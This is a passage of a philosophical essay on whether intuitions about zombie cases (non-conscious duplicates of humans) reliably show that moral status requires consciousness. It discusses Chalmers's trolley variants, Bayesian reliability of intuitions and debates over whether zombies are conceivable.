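# Whether intuitions about zombie cases are reliable guides to moral status

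## What zombie cases are and what they are meant to show

In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined duplicate of a human being that has no conscious experience. It talks, works, pulls its hand off a hot stove and complains that the hand hurts, but it feels nothing. Philosophers of mind devised zombies for an argument about whether physical facts can account for consciousness. Moral philosophers now also use them to ask whether killing a zombie would be wrong, or as wrong as killing a human. Many people answer that the zombie matters less or does not matter at all. Some philosophers treat that answer as evidence that a being must be capable of experience to matter morally. Others suspect that the answer comes from the way people picture zombies and is a poor guide to morality.

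### Experience, moral status and the zombie

"Experience" and "phenomenal consciousness" mean the same thing. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives the usual definition, on which conscious beings are those with an inner point of view, so that there is something it is like to be them. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a cup, so cups are not conscious. Tasting coffee, having a headache, hearing a door slam and following a line of thought are all experiences in this sense.

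A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. It has full status if it matters as much as an ordinary human and in the same way, and partial status if it matters to any lesser extent. On the standard view that Chalmers reports, humans have full status, dogs have partial status and cups have none. Something can matter morally without having moral status. Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, points out that destroying a rainforest or a great painting for one's own convenience would be monstrous, although on his view neither has moral status. He says they have derived moral significance, meaning that they matter because of what they do for beings that have moral status.

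The consciousness requirement is the claim that only beings capable of experience have moral status. On a weaker version, only full moral status requires this capacity. A person in dreamless sleep has no experience at that moment, but she still meets the requirement because she retains the capacity for it, which a zombie never had.

Chalmers's web page *zombies on the web* distinguishes philosophical zombies from Hollywood zombies, which are reanimated corpses, and from the zombies of Haitian tradition, which seem to be defined by a lack of free will. Philosophical zombies behave normally but have no experiences, while the other two kinds typically behave oddly and may well have some experiences.

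How exact the duplicate has to be depends on the argument. In 1970 Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" whose brain states matched ours but who felt no pain and saw no colours. In 1974 Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle everything about the mind, including consciousness. That argument requires a physically exact copy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry explains, many physicalists already accept that a copy matching us only in behaviour or function might lack experience, so such a copy would not count against their view.

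The moral argument does not require a physical duplicate, and Chalmers lets the reader choose which kind of zombie to imagine. A physical duplicate matches a human in every physical detail. A functional duplicate matches in the causal organisation of its inner states, as a being with silicon chips in place of neurons might. A behavioural duplicate matches only in outward behaviour. A reader who cannot make sense of any of these may imagine the non-conscious system that comes closest to an ordinary human.

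Philosophers dispute whether a physical duplicate of a person without experience is coherent, whereas few would object to the idea of a robot that behaves like a person and feels nothing. But the robot also differs from a person in what it is made of and how it works, so anyone who judges that it matters less could be responding to those differences.

### From a verdict to a requirement

A verdict is a person's judgement about a case, such as "save the human, not the zombies." The argument from such verdicts to the consciousness requirement has four steps.

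1. A zombie matters less than its conscious twin.
2. The zombie and the twin differ only in experience.
3. So the zombie matters less because it lacks experience.
4. So full moral status requires the capacity for experience.

Someone who judges that the zombie does not matter at all can use that stronger judgement in step 1 and conclude in step 4 that having any moral status requires experience.

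Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Comparing the twins shows, at most, that a human's other features, taken together, are not enough for full status without experience. A very different non-conscious being might still have some feature, absent in humans, that would be enough. Defenders of the requirement therefore need the further assumption, which is plausible, that if intelligence, speech, plans and friendships are not enough without experience, nothing else is.

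The comparison also can't show which experiences matter, because a zombie lacks all of them. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer based moral status on the capacity to suffer and to enjoy. Chalmers thinks that view is too narrow, and holds that a being that consciously thought and acted but never felt pleasure or pain would matter about as much as a human does. Smithies sides with Bentham and Singer, but he and Chalmers give the same verdict when the choice is between a human and a group of zombies, as their theories imply.

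Steps 1 and 2 must both be true of the same case. The twins differ only in experience by stipulation, so nobody can dispute this about the case as written. A reader's verdict, however, is a reaction to the case as she imagines it. A reader who hears "zombie" might picture a moving shop mannequin and judge that it matters less than a human. She may well be right about the mannequin, but it has no plans, wishes or friends, so it differs from a human in much more than experience. If she is right, step 1 is true of the mannequin and step 2 is true of the zombie as described, so the conclusion does not follow for either.

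In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, Robert Wiblin suggested that people asked about zombies imagine them as objects with no inner experience, while people asked about conscious beings that feel no pleasure or pain imagine agents and feel bound to treat them as such. People can also make the opposite mistake and imagine too much. Chalmers conceded to Wiblin that when he pictures those conscious but unfeeling beings, he may be tacitly giving them some feeling. A reader who did this with a zombie would spare it because of feelings it doesn't have.

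People may find it hard to imagine a being that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experience. In the three experiments of *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, 652 English-speaking adults judged whether beings were conscious from how those beings behaved. Those beliefs in turn affected how much moral status they granted, which fits the zombie argument's assumption that moral judgements respond to consciousness. But a zombie displays all the behaviour of a conscious human, so readers have to set aside the cues they would normally rely on and accept the philosopher's stipulation that it has no experience.

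### Three choices on the trolley tracks

The best-known moral use of zombies is an adaptation of the trolley problem. In *Reality+*, his 2022 book on virtual worlds, Chalmers asks the reader to imagine driving a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the reader switches tracks, which will kill five zombies instead. He asks readers to ignore whether the zombies are useful to anyone. In his polls, most people say they would switch and kill the zombies, while a distinct minority say that zombies count for as much as humans and that the human should die.

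In the later article, the reader must choose which of two tracks the trolley takes, so someone who dislikes intervening can no longer let the human die by doing nothing. Chalmers also adds two further choices around the original one, and together the three give a rough measure of the reader's intuitions.

Assigning a number to a zombie's life helps, though Chalmers does not do this. We can give a human life a weight of 1 and a zombie's life a weight of *w*, and assume for now that weights add up across lives.

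Chalmers has a strong judgement that, given a choice between saving one human and one zombie, one should save the human. This implies only that *w*, the zombie's moral weight relative to the human's, is less than 1, since even a value of 0.99 would settle the choice. The judgement therefore shows that consciousness counts for something, but not how much. Someone who finds the two deaths equally bad, by contrast, is committed to thinking that consciousness adds nothing to the moral weight of the features the human and the zombie share.

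Chalmers still favours saving the human when there are five zombies on the other track, though he calls this judgement weaker but reasonably strong. On this judgement, five zombies' lives together weigh less than one human's, so each weighs less than a fifth as much. That is hard to reconcile with full moral status but compatible with partial status. If a zombie mattered a tenth as much as a human, for example, five zombies would still matter less than one human.

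The last choice is between saving one conscious chicken and saving a whole planet of humanoid zombies. Suppose the planet holds eight billion zombies and a chicken has a thousandth of a human's moral weight (both figures are invented for illustration). Saving the chicken then implies that a zombie has less than one eight-trillionth of a human's moral weight, which is practically nothing. Only this case of the three bears on whether zombies have any moral status at all, and it is also the one without a settled verdict. Chalmers reports that people divide widely over it. In the book he wrote that his own intuition wavers; in the article he calls his intuitions quite unclear and adds that in practice he would be uncomfortable killing the planet.

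The assumption that small claims add up is open to doubt. Some people think that no number of small claims can outweigh one serious claim, so they could save the chicken and still believe that each zombie matters a little. Anyone who thinks that trees and forests matter in their own right, as some environmentalists do, also has a reason to think that zombies matter at least as much, even before considering a trolley case.

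Smithies argues more generally that trolley problems are an unreliable guide to moral status because a choice about whom to save may reflect derived significance. He uses this to explain why Chalmers wavers. If conscious beings valued a planet of zombies highly enough, it might be permissible to let a chicken die for it, much as one might accept some loss to preserve a rainforest, and the zombies would still have no moral status. This is a good objection to inferring from "save the planet" that zombies matter for their own sake. It is a much weaker objection to the verdict on the five zombies, because derived significance could only have added to the reasons for saving them, and most people, including Smithies, still send the trolley their way.

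In *Reality+*, Chalmers separates a weak conclusion, that consciousness is relevant to moral status, from a strong one, that non-conscious creatures do not matter at all. In the article, he finds a strong intuitive case that consciousness matters a great deal, and a somewhat weaker one that full or partial status requires it. He adds that it would not be unreasonable to hold that a being without consciousness could have partial status, and perhaps even full status.

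Other philosophers use the same case against the consciousness requirement. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, whose argument Veit describes and opposes in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, imagine a being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one in every respect but has no experience. They object that anyone who accepts the requirement must deny that things can go well or badly for this being. The two sides agree on what the requirement implies about zombies but disagree about whether the implication is believable, so it is important to know how much intuitions about zombies are worth as evidence.

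### What "reliable" means

In the interview, Wiblin said he was sceptical of probing intuitions in this way because they are so often "polluted by other considerations". Chalmers partly agreed, but added that people who think only pleasure and pain matter are also relying on intuitions. Distrusting all intuitions would therefore favour neither side, and we need a way to judge how reliable particular intuitions are.

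Nevin Climenhaga, in *When are intuitions a good guide to reality?*, argues that some intuitions are better evidence than others, depending on how much more likely we would be to have them if their content were true than if it were false. He was answering Edouard Machery, who holds that intuitions vary too much with culture and with the wording of a thought experiment for philosophers to rely on them. Climenhaga's example is an infinite hotel, which could lose a guest and still have the same number of guests. Such a hotel seems impossible, but this intuition is weak evidence because people have only ever dealt with finite collections, so the hotel would probably seem impossible to them even if it were possible.

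A verdict about zombies is reliable to the extent that people would be more likely to give it if the consciousness requirement were true than if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate how much the verdict should change our confidence in the requirement. The numbers that follow are invented.

Start from even odds, a probability of 0.5 that the requirement is true. Suppose that a person would give the verdict "the zombie does not matter" 80% of the time if the requirement were true and 20% of the time if it were false. On hearing the verdict, the probability of the requirement becomes

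(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

Now keep the 80% and suppose that people would give the same verdict 60% of the time even if the requirement were false, perhaps because the word "zombie" puts them off. The result is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

The person is equally sure of the verdict in both calculations, but in the second the verdict barely moves the probability from 0.5. If the two rates were equal, for example both 95%, nearly everyone would agree, but their agreement would be no evidence for the verdict. So a poll showing that most people would kill the zombies cannot by itself establish that the verdict is reliable.

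The arithmetic also explains why the choice between one human and one zombie gives so little support to the claim that moral status requires consciousness. Many people who think a zombie has some moral status would still save the human, so that verdict is likely whether or not the claim is true. The verdict may be an excellent guide to whether consciousness matters morally but a poor guide to whether moral status requires it. An intuition's reliability therefore always has to be judged for a particular claim.

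Nobody can measure the two rates directly. The requirement is either always true or always false, so we cannot compare people's verdicts under both conditions. But we can look for causes that would produce the verdict whether or not the requirement was true, such as prior belief. Neil Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, argues that many accounts that rest moral considerability on consciousness use question-begging arguments, which assume what they set out to prove. Someone who already accepts the requirement and uses it to decide about the zombie would be reasoning this way, since she would reach the same verdict if the requirement were false.

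Six checks on a zombie case help in estimating how likely the verdict would be if the requirement were false.

1. Check that the case is coherent, since a reader cannot give a verdict about a physically exact duplicate without experience if the idea of one makes no sense.
2. Check that the reader has left nothing out by accident, such as the duplicate's thoughts or its friendships, when told to take away experience alone.
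3. Check what the word "zombie" adds, because a word's most familiar meaning can go on shaping judgement after the context has cancelled it, a bias that *Zombie Intuitions* examines through surveys, corpus studies and an experiment.
4. Ask again with the duplicate's preferences and agency spelled out, because Chalmers allows, at least for the sake of argument, that a zombie could have desires.
5. Check whether the reader believes the stipulation, since someone who half suspects that the zombies feel something will hesitate to kill them on that account.
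6. Check which view of consciousness the verdict assumes, because a person who takes consciousness to be something over and above the workings of the brain and a person who takes it to consist in those workings will not be subtracting the same thing.

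## Check that the case is coherent

The natural zombie to compare with a conscious twin is an exact physical duplicate, because the two then differ only in experience. But philosophers dispute whether the idea of such a being is coherent. If it is contradictory, then step 1 of the argument, that a zombie matters less than its twin, is not a judgement about any possible being.

The dispute developed around an argument against physicalism. Chalmers states the argument in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, using P for all the truths of microphysics and Q for some truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious.

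1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

A world in which P is true and Q is false is a zombie world. Philosophers who think zombies are incoherent reject premise 1. Others accept premise 1 but reject premise 2, so they think zombies are coherently conceivable but impossible. The moral argument depends on premise 1 but does not require physicalism to be false. Whether it also requires zombies to be possible depends on how much we can learn from an impossible case.

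### Why a functionalist finds no such case

Functionalists hold that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is. In *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, Katalin Balog (1999) gives a deliberately crude example in which "pain" means an internal state that is caused by harmful stimuli and typically causes aversive behaviour.

Suppose this definition is right, and a woman burns her hand on a stove. Her exact physical duplicate burns its hand too. The burn puts the duplicate into an internal state that makes it snatch its hand back and swear. The definition requires nothing more for pain, so the duplicate is in pain, and an author who adds "but it feels nothing" contradicts her own description. A better definition would be longer, but the same argument would apply, because a physical duplicate's states have every cause and effect that such a definition could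 mention.

The same reasoning covers a copy with silicon chips in place of neurons, provided that its inner states have the same causes and effects as hers. Moving and speaking as she does is not enough, because functionalists care about how inner states are organised. They can allow that a machine feels nothing if it produces the same behaviour in a very different way.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies*, describes a zombie's pain in detail. He borrows Ned Block's term "ersatz pain" for a state that does everything pain does but involves no feeling. Ersatz pain would still make its owner strongly want it to stop. It would range from trivial to agonising, grab attention and seem to be in the knee or even in a missing limb. A torturer could use it to extract a confession. McDermott puts an asterisk before each mental word to mark that the zombie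 has only an imitation of the real thing, and concludes that zombies are "us, with asterisks". He thinks the asterisks make no difference, so the concept of a zombie, once filled in, is just the concept of a person.

He draws a comparison with people who believe that paper dollars have intrinsic value beyond how everyone treats them. These people imagine a world where dollars lack this value but everyone still earns, hoards and spends them exactly as here. They think they have removed something, but people in that world still value money, and their valuing it does everything the intrinsic value was supposed to do.

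The comparison persuades because most of us already think money is valuable only because people treat it as valuable. Someone who thinks pain is a feeling, and snatching one's hand back is merely its effect, has no reason to accept the parallel. She will say the asterisk marks the feeling the zombie lacks. Similarly, Balog finds functionalist definitions of pain implausible because when she thinks she is in pain, she isn't thinking about her behaviour. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Robert Kirk accepts that functionalism makes zombies impossible but adds that simply assuming functionalism when attacking them would beg the question. The objection is therefore only as strong as the independent case for functionalism.

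A functionalist also does not have to claim that her view is true by definition. She can say that scientists might discover that pain is a functional state, as they discovered that water is H2O. Zombies would then be impossible, but she could still conceive of them.

### What it takes to conceive of a zombie

Roughly, Chalmers counts a hypothesis as conceivable when nobody can rule it out a priori, meaning by reasoning alone. He then draws two distinctions.

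One distinction concerns how good the reasoning is. A hypothesis is prima facie conceivable for someone who cannot rule it out on initial consideration, and ideally conceivable if even perfect reflection would not rule it out. The denial of a complicated theorem is prima facie conceivable for most people, who cannot immediately refute it, but it is not ideally conceivable because a proof of the theorem refutes it. It is not conceivable in either sense that two and two make five. A flying pig is prima facie conceivable and almost certainly ideally conceivable.

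The other distinction is between negative and positive conceivability. A hypothesis is negatively conceivable if nobody can rule it out, and positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. For ideal positive conceivability, Chalmers requires that one can fill in any further details of the imagined situation without revealing a contradiction, and that ideal reflection confirms that the hypothesis is true in that situation.

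The second part is easy to overlook. Someone who imagines mathematicians announcing that they have refuted a famous conjecture may believe she has imagined the conjecture being false, but she has imagined only an announcement, which could be mistaken. A reader who pictures the duplicate at the stove could make a similar error. However many details she adds, from the nerve signals to the duplicate's complaints to its sister that evening, she should ask whether she has pictured a being without experience or an ordinary burned woman whom she has merely described as feeling nothing.

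Chalmers thinks that the zombie case is coherent. Since it seems coherent at first, he wants opponents to show where the contradiction is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an argument from his 1996 book that starts from a case of Block's. Tiny people disable your brain and do its work themselves, each using a phone to pass on the signals of one neuron. Many people think that this system might not be conscious, and that possibility is all Chalmers needs. He asks why, if we can conceive of the system having no experience, replacing the tiny people with neurons should make that inconceivable.

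Chalmers also argues that further reflection will not uncover a contradiction. Physics describes only structure and change. To derive experience from that description, we would need a concept of experience that was also about structure and change, and the only remotely tenable candidate is a functional concept. Chalmers rejects functional definitions of experience, so he concludes that no such derivation will be found. The argument therefore fails for anyone who accepts a functional definition.

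Some philosophers object that limited beings like us cannot know what would survive perfect reflection. Chalmers replies that we know some such things, for example that it is ideally conceivable that someone exists and not ideally conceivable that 0 = 1. That is a fair reply to a blanket objection, but these are easy cases, and philosophers still disagree about zombies after decades of work.

If a reader assessing a moral verdict about zombies finds them easy to picture, she has shown only that they are prima facie conceivable for her. She would probably find them just as easy to picture if the idea contained a contradiction that nobody had noticed, so the ease is weak evidence that the idea is coherent.

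### The search for a contradiction

In 1975 Sydney Shoemaker began a debate about whether a being could match us functionally but lack qualia, the felt qualities of experiences. His argument against the possibility of such beings concerns self-knowledge and can be put in four steps.

1. In a functional duplicate, the state that stands in for pain has all of pain's effects, including the belief that one is in pain.
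2. So the duplicate has that belief although it feels nothing.
3. So the feeling makes no difference to the belief, and nobody can tell by introspection whether her own pains feel like anything.
4. But we can tell, so there could be no such duplicate.

The weak point is the step from 2 to 3. A defender of Block, who took the opposing side, can reply that a different cause in the duplicate does not stop the feeling from having effects in us. A battery can move a clock's hands, but in a clockwork clock the spring still moves them. Michael Tye's 2006 paper on absent qualia is one rebuttal of Block, and Tye, like Shoemaker, holds that zombies are inconceivable.

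The clock reply works well for a duplicate with silicon chips, because the chips do what neurons do in us. It works less well for an exact physical duplicate. If the zombie's physical parts are enough to produce the belief, the same parts seem to be enough in its twin, and it is hard to see what the twin's feeling adds.

Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism in 1974 but later came to think that they are incoherent. In *Zapping the Zombies*, an article for general readers, he grants that the idea at least seems to make sense and then asks whether it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his later argument begins with a zombie world in which every physical event has a physical cause. If we can conceive of this world, we can also conceive of adding qualia to it. The added qualia would have no effects, since physical causes already account for everything that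 happens. Epiphenomenalism is the view that experience has no effects.

The people in the world with the added qualia supposedly attend to their experiences, remember them and compare them, which Kirk calls "epistemic contact". Attending and comparing are causal processes. Qualia without effects cannot take part in them, so the body has to carry them out. But the body only produces the qualia, which vary in step with it, and Kirk argues that these links are not enough to put anyone in contact with her experiences. So the people must have this contact and cannot have it, which is a contradiction.

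John Perry claimed that anyone who finds zombies conceivable must be presupposing epiphenomenalism. Chalmers replies that many philosophers who find zombies conceivable also think that experience affects behaviour. This is a good answer to Perry but not to Kirk, whose argument needs only the claim that epiphenomenalism is conceivable, not that it is true or that anyone believes it.

Chalmers has another reply that does answer Kirk's argument. He holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that their mere presence in the right physical setting constitutes our thoughts about them and justifies what we claim to know. Someone who accepts this will deny that an experience must have effects for us to be in contact with it. Kirk's argument therefore commits a defender of zombies to a substantial view about self-knowledge, but it does not show that her own views are contradictory.

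Eric Marcus (2004) questions whether anyone has imagined a zombie. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering, which also rejects zombies, sets out his reasoning. Marcus holds that consciousness has to be imagined from the inside, and a zombie has no inner experience to imagine. He adds that leaving something out of an imagined scene differs from imagining that it is absent. Someone who pictures a happy family without thinking about their toes has not pictured a family that lacks toes. Similarly, someone who pictures a physical duplicate without thinking about its experience has not pictured a duplicate that lacks experience.

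Chalmers responds that absences are easy to imagine, since we can imagine a world without angels or a world with only one particle. According to Reducing Suffering, Casey Woodling denies that we must imagine consciousness from the inside. He can know that skydiving is like something for his brother without imagining the jump from his brother's point of view. Torin Alter had already criticised Marcus for relying on too restrictive a principle about imagination. In *Imagining Zombies*, Woodling (2014) agrees that Marcus relies on such a principle but argues that Alter misidentified it.

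I think these replies defeat the claim that nobody could imagine a zombie, but not the warning about toes. Reducing Suffering points out that a family without toes would differ in other ways, since they would walk differently and might need medical care. A person who had only forgotten about toes would imagine none of this. So a reader can believe she has imagined a zombie when she has only stopped thinking about experience, and her verdict would then be about an ordinary person she had described incompletely.

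Another challenge starts from how we would treat zombies if we met them. Tanney (2004) begins *On the Conceptual, Psychological, and Moral Status of Zombies* by explaining that if creatures we could not tell apart from humans lacked experience, theories that tie the mind closely to physical make-up, function or behaviour would seem to have left out something mental. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) cites Tanney and Louise Antony when discussing what we should do if a scientist told us that certain people were zombies. He thinks we should sooner doubt the scientist than withhold our sympathy.

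Everything that leads us to credit other people with experience would lead us to credit zombies with it too, so nothing could ever count in favour of denying it to them. To conclude from this that zombies are incoherent, one would have to assume that a difference nothing could ever reveal is no difference. That assumption is doubtful because it relies on something like verificationism, the view that a claim has meaning only if someone could check it, which few defenders of zombies would accept. Madva allows us to stipulate that we have conclusive proof, so the case can go ahead. But the thought about the scientist is still a reason for caution about real beings, because we can't stipulate such proof about them.

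Chalmers could make his argument against physicalism without zombies. It would be enough to conceive of a physical duplicate whose experience differed for one moment by a slight shade of colour in the background of its vision. Moral philosophers cannot use this duplicate instead of a zombie, because nobody thinks that a slightly different shade affects how much someone matters. An objection that applies only to complete zombies could therefore damage the moral argument but leave the case against physicalism intact.

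A larger difference in experience could matter morally. Madva imagines Vera, who functions normally but feels the glow of praise when blamed and the sting of blame when praised. But he admits that Vera may be harder to conceive of than someone who sees colours differently, because pleasant and unpleasant feelings are so closely tied to what we pursue and avoid.

### Zombies and anti-zombies

Keith Frankish argued in 2007 that physicalists can use conceivability just as well as their opponents can. He described "anti-zombies", physical duplicates of us that have nothing nonphysical about them and whose physical makeup alone gives them a full conscious life. Richard Brown calls such beings "shombies". An anti-zombie seems as easy to conceive of as a zombie, so if whatever is conceivable is possible, anti-zombies are possible.

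Zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. If an anti-zombie is possible, the physical facts about us are enough for consciousness, so any being that shared all those facts would be conscious and zombies would be impossible. Anyone who holds that ideal conceivability guarantees possibility must therefore say that at most one of the two is ideally conceivable, even if both seem conceivable at first.

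The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the most promising reply for Chalmers's side is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable, but a physicalist can equally deny that zombies are. Bruno Cortesi's *The Conceivability Wars* (2026) describes two other responses. One is to accept that both are conceivable but deny that conceivability implies possibility. The other is to hold that better science will eventually reveal which of the two only seemed conceivable.

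Cortesi argues that the contest is less even than the defenders of shombies claim. He relies on a thesis he calls phenomenal essentialism, which holds that a person can grasp what an experience essentially is by thinking of it in terms of how it feels. On this view, if something hurts, it is pain and could not have failed to be pain. He combines this thesis with an assumption he finds in Chalmers's original argument, that whatever depends on more basic things is nothing over and above them. Together, he argues, they conflict with a reductive physicalism on which zombies are ideally inconceivable.

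He says physicalism may be true, but he finds phenomenal essentialism highly plausible. He therefore thinks a physicalist who finds zombies inconceivable must either explain away its appeal or adopt a less reductive view. A physicalist can do either, so the disagreement becomes one about whether feelings reveal their own nature. People who disagree about zombies are likely to disagree about this too.

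This stalemate is a problem for anyone who thinks that being able to picture a zombie shows the case is coherent. The same person can usually picture an anti-zombie too, and if conceivability guarantees possibility, she has made a mistake in picturing at least one of them.

### Conceivable but impossible

Many physicalists reject that guarantee. They grant that reasoning alone cannot rule out a physical duplicate without experience, but hold that no such duplicate could exist. They usually rely on Saul Kripke's point about water. Nobody could have worked out a priori that water is H2O, but if it is, it could not have been anything else. A planet with some other clear, drinkable liquid in its oceans would have a substitute for water. If pain is a certain physical state in the same way, then a being in that state is in pain, however easily we can conceive of the state without the pain.

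These physicalists need to explain why pain and the brain state seem so different if they are the same thing. Many say that we have two kinds of concept for one property. We think of pain scientifically, in terms of its place in the brain, and also through how it feels, and we can't work out from the concepts alone that they refer to the same thing. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* describes this as dualism about concepts but not about what exists.

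Chalmers replies that pain differs from water. When we think that water might not have been H2O, we are thinking of a real possibility, the planet with the substitute. Pain has no such substitute, because anything that feels like pain is pain. So he asks what real possibility we are thinking of when we imagine a zombie. If zombies themselves are possible, physicalism is false. Otherwise, we are thinking of a being that matches us in everything physics describes but differs in the inner nature of its matter. That answer leads to Russellian monism, the view that this hidden nature makes us conscious.

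A physicalist can say that we can coherently think of zombies even though no possible world matches the thought. Chalmers compares this to believing that God exists necessarily although reasoning alone cannot prove it, so that a godless universe is conceivable but impossible. He thinks that such necessities are brute and inexplicable, and that the only motive for positing one between brain and experience is to save physicalism. Brian Loar, a physicalist who held this kind of view, put the burden of proof on the other side. He thought it fair to ask why having two concepts should mean that there are two properties.

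This view is a less serious problem for the moral argument than the claim that zombies are incoherent. A physicalist of this kind thinks that zombies could not exist, but she finds no contradiction in the description of one, so she still has a case to judge.

### What incoherence would do to the verdict

If the exact duplicate is incoherent, one response is that there is nothing to judge. On the functionalist's view, a complete description of a zombie describes a person, so "the zombie matters less than its twin" would mean that one of two people who are alike in every respect matters less than the other. Rephrasing the verdict as an "if" statement doesn't help, because on the standard treatment every "if" statement about an impossible situation is true. "If there were zombies, they would not matter" would be true, but so would "if there were zombies, they would matter as much as we do".

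This response takes evidence away from both sides. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would lose their counterexample to the consciousness requirement, a physically identical being without experience. The requirement could still be true, since someone can consistently believe that moral status requires experience and that anything organised like a human has experience. Madva says something similar about moral responsibility, the kind that makes a person deserve praise or blame. If any being as complex as a normal person must be conscious, he writes, "so much the worse for the possibility of zombies", and he counts this in favour of the view that responsibility requires consciousness.

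Another response is that we can learn from a supposition even if it is impossible. Madva, whose subject is again responsibility, defends the use of zombies although he doubts that there could be any. Levy had argued that a functional duplicate can deliberate, control itself and act just as we do, so experience cannot be necessary for responsibility. Madva replies that discussing zombies can help us work out which experiences matter and why. He also thinks that people will have to decide whether to praise and blame autonomous robots.

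Madva gives the example of Zed, an ordinary man who has spells in which he behaves as usual but feels nothing. During one spell, he tearfully tells a close friend how grateful he is for their friendship. Madva asks whether the friend, on later finding out about the spell, would feel cheated or want to have the conversation again. A reader can answer without deciding whether such spells could happen, and can learn something from her answer about what she values in gratitude.

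People reason this way about other things they consider impossible. A believer who thinks God necessarily exists can still ask whether cruelty would be wrong if there were no God. If she answers that it would, she has learned that God's commands are not her only reason for objecting to cruelty. Similarly, a physicalist who thinks zombies are conceivable but impossible can learn from her verdict about them whether she values people for their experience.

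A reader's verdict on a case is informative when she can hold the whole supposition in mind. If the supposition contradicts itself, she has to drop part of it to have something definite to judge, probably without noticing. She may drop the zombie's thoughts and wishes and judge something like the mannequin mentioned earlier, or drop the absence of experience and judge a person. Two readers with the same moral views could then disagree about the zombie. Their verdicts alone would not show which part each had dropped, although we could ask them to describe the being they had in mind.

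The remaining response is to use one of the looser cases that Chalmers permits, the loosest being whichever non-conscious system is closest to a human. The table compares the drawbacks of each choice.

| Kind of duplicate | Who can accept that it could lack experience | What else differs between the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Dualists; some physicalists can suppose it but think it impossible | Nothing physical, functional or behavioural |
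| Functional, such as silicon chips for neurons | Dualists, and physicalists who think that experience depends on what a being is made of | The material |
| Behavioural | Almost everyone except behaviourists | The material and the inner organisation, and so perhaps beliefs, wishes and plans |
| Closest non-conscious system | Everyone who thinks there could be one | Whatever the reader thinks experience requires |

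More readers can accept the cases further down the table, but the twins in those cases differ in more ways besides experience. Madva reports that when Joshua Shepherd asked people about humanoid machines that acted just like humans but had no sensations, they tended to agree that such machines were conceivable. This is unsurprising, since a machine can act like a human without having a human's inner organisation. But because the machine's organisation may differ too, comparing it with a human does not isolate experience.

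The moral argument faces a dilemma. The exact duplicate differs from us only in lacking experience, but the case may be incoherent. The behavioural duplicate is coherent, but it may also lack functions that matter morally, such as having plans that someone could frustrate. The functional duplicate seems to avoid both problems, because its only other difference is its material, and few people think that silicon matters less than carbon in itself. Dualists can use this case, and so can physicalists who think that experience depends on biology. Functionalists cannot, because they think that beings with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, so any duplicate they can accept as lacking experience must also differ in function.

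A functionalist might reply that this is no problem, because she thinks experience is a certain kind of function, so removing one removes the other. That reply would work if a case removed exactly the functions that make up experience and kept all the others, including those behind wishes and plans. To write such a case, an author would need to say which functions make up experience, and functionalists disagree about that. The usual behavioural duplicate does not meet this condition, because its description specifies only what it does and leaves open what goes on inside.

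Chalmers's polls about the five zombies have a further problem if respondents also decided for themselves what kind of duplicate to imagine. A dualist who sends the trolley towards the zombies may be imagining exact copies of people, while a functionalist who does the same may be imagining robots with nothing like a human mind. Both count as votes to kill the zombies, but only the dualist has compared beings that differ in experience alone.

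## Check that nothing has been left out by accident

Even if the idea of a zombie is coherent, a reader can accidentally imagine one that lacks more than experience, as the reader who pictured a shop mannequin did. Daniel Dennett claims in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995) that philosophers who say they can conceive of zombies always make this mistake and "end up imagining something that violates their own definition". He was writing about consciousness rather than ethics, but a moral verdict about a zombie can go wrong in the same way.

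### Words, moths and hot stoves

Dennett was responding to *Conversations with Zombies* (1994), in which Todd Moody looked for a difference in behaviour between zombies and us. Moody imagined a planet much like ours whose people talk and act very much as we do but feel nothing. He granted that a zombie who grew up among humans might learn to talk fluently about dreams and feelings. But he thought that a planet of zombies could never have invented such talk, because its people would have no inner life to name. Their language would have no words for dreaming or seeing, which would reveal that they were zombies.

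Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, replied that zombies could invent these words. Zombies might notice that their neighbours sometimes walk into trees, start shouting warnings, and come to call having one's eyes pointed the right way "seeing". Their speech centres might stay active while they recharged at night, and in the morning they would report the resulting stories as "dreams". They would describe themselves as conscious, and their philosophers could worry that some of the neighbours were zombies. But Flanagan and Polger claimed only that this was possible. They thought it extremely implausible that Moody's zombies would develop a vocabulary for the mind.

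Dennett thinks this concession repeats Moody's mistake. Zombies behave exactly as we do, so they were just as likely as we were to develop words for the mind.

He is right about an exact physical duplicate of our planet, at least if every physical event there has a physical cause. The first person on Earth to say "I had a strange dream" has a twin there who says it on the same morning. His claim is less secure for a planet that merely resembles ours, because the description leaves open what its people would come to say, and Moody described his zombies only as very similar to us. But people who lack our words are not our duplicates, so a reader who has Moody's planet in mind is not thinking of the beings that the moral argument needs.

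Another example concerns pain and sex. Flanagan and Polger asked what a male luna moth would gain from feeling lust, when it could simply detect a female's scent and fly towards it. Dennett sees no reason to think moths feel lust, and he worries that the comparison tempts people to reason wrongly that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves and breed like luna moths, but would not be upset by memories of pain or have sexual fantasies. He says he has tested this train of thought on his students, but he reports no numbers, so this is a teacher's observation rather than an experiment.

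The students mistakenly left out everything pain does beyond the reflex. If a woman who burned her hand yesterday winces when she remembers it, complains to a friend and keeps her sleeve away from the stove, her zombie duplicate does all of this too.

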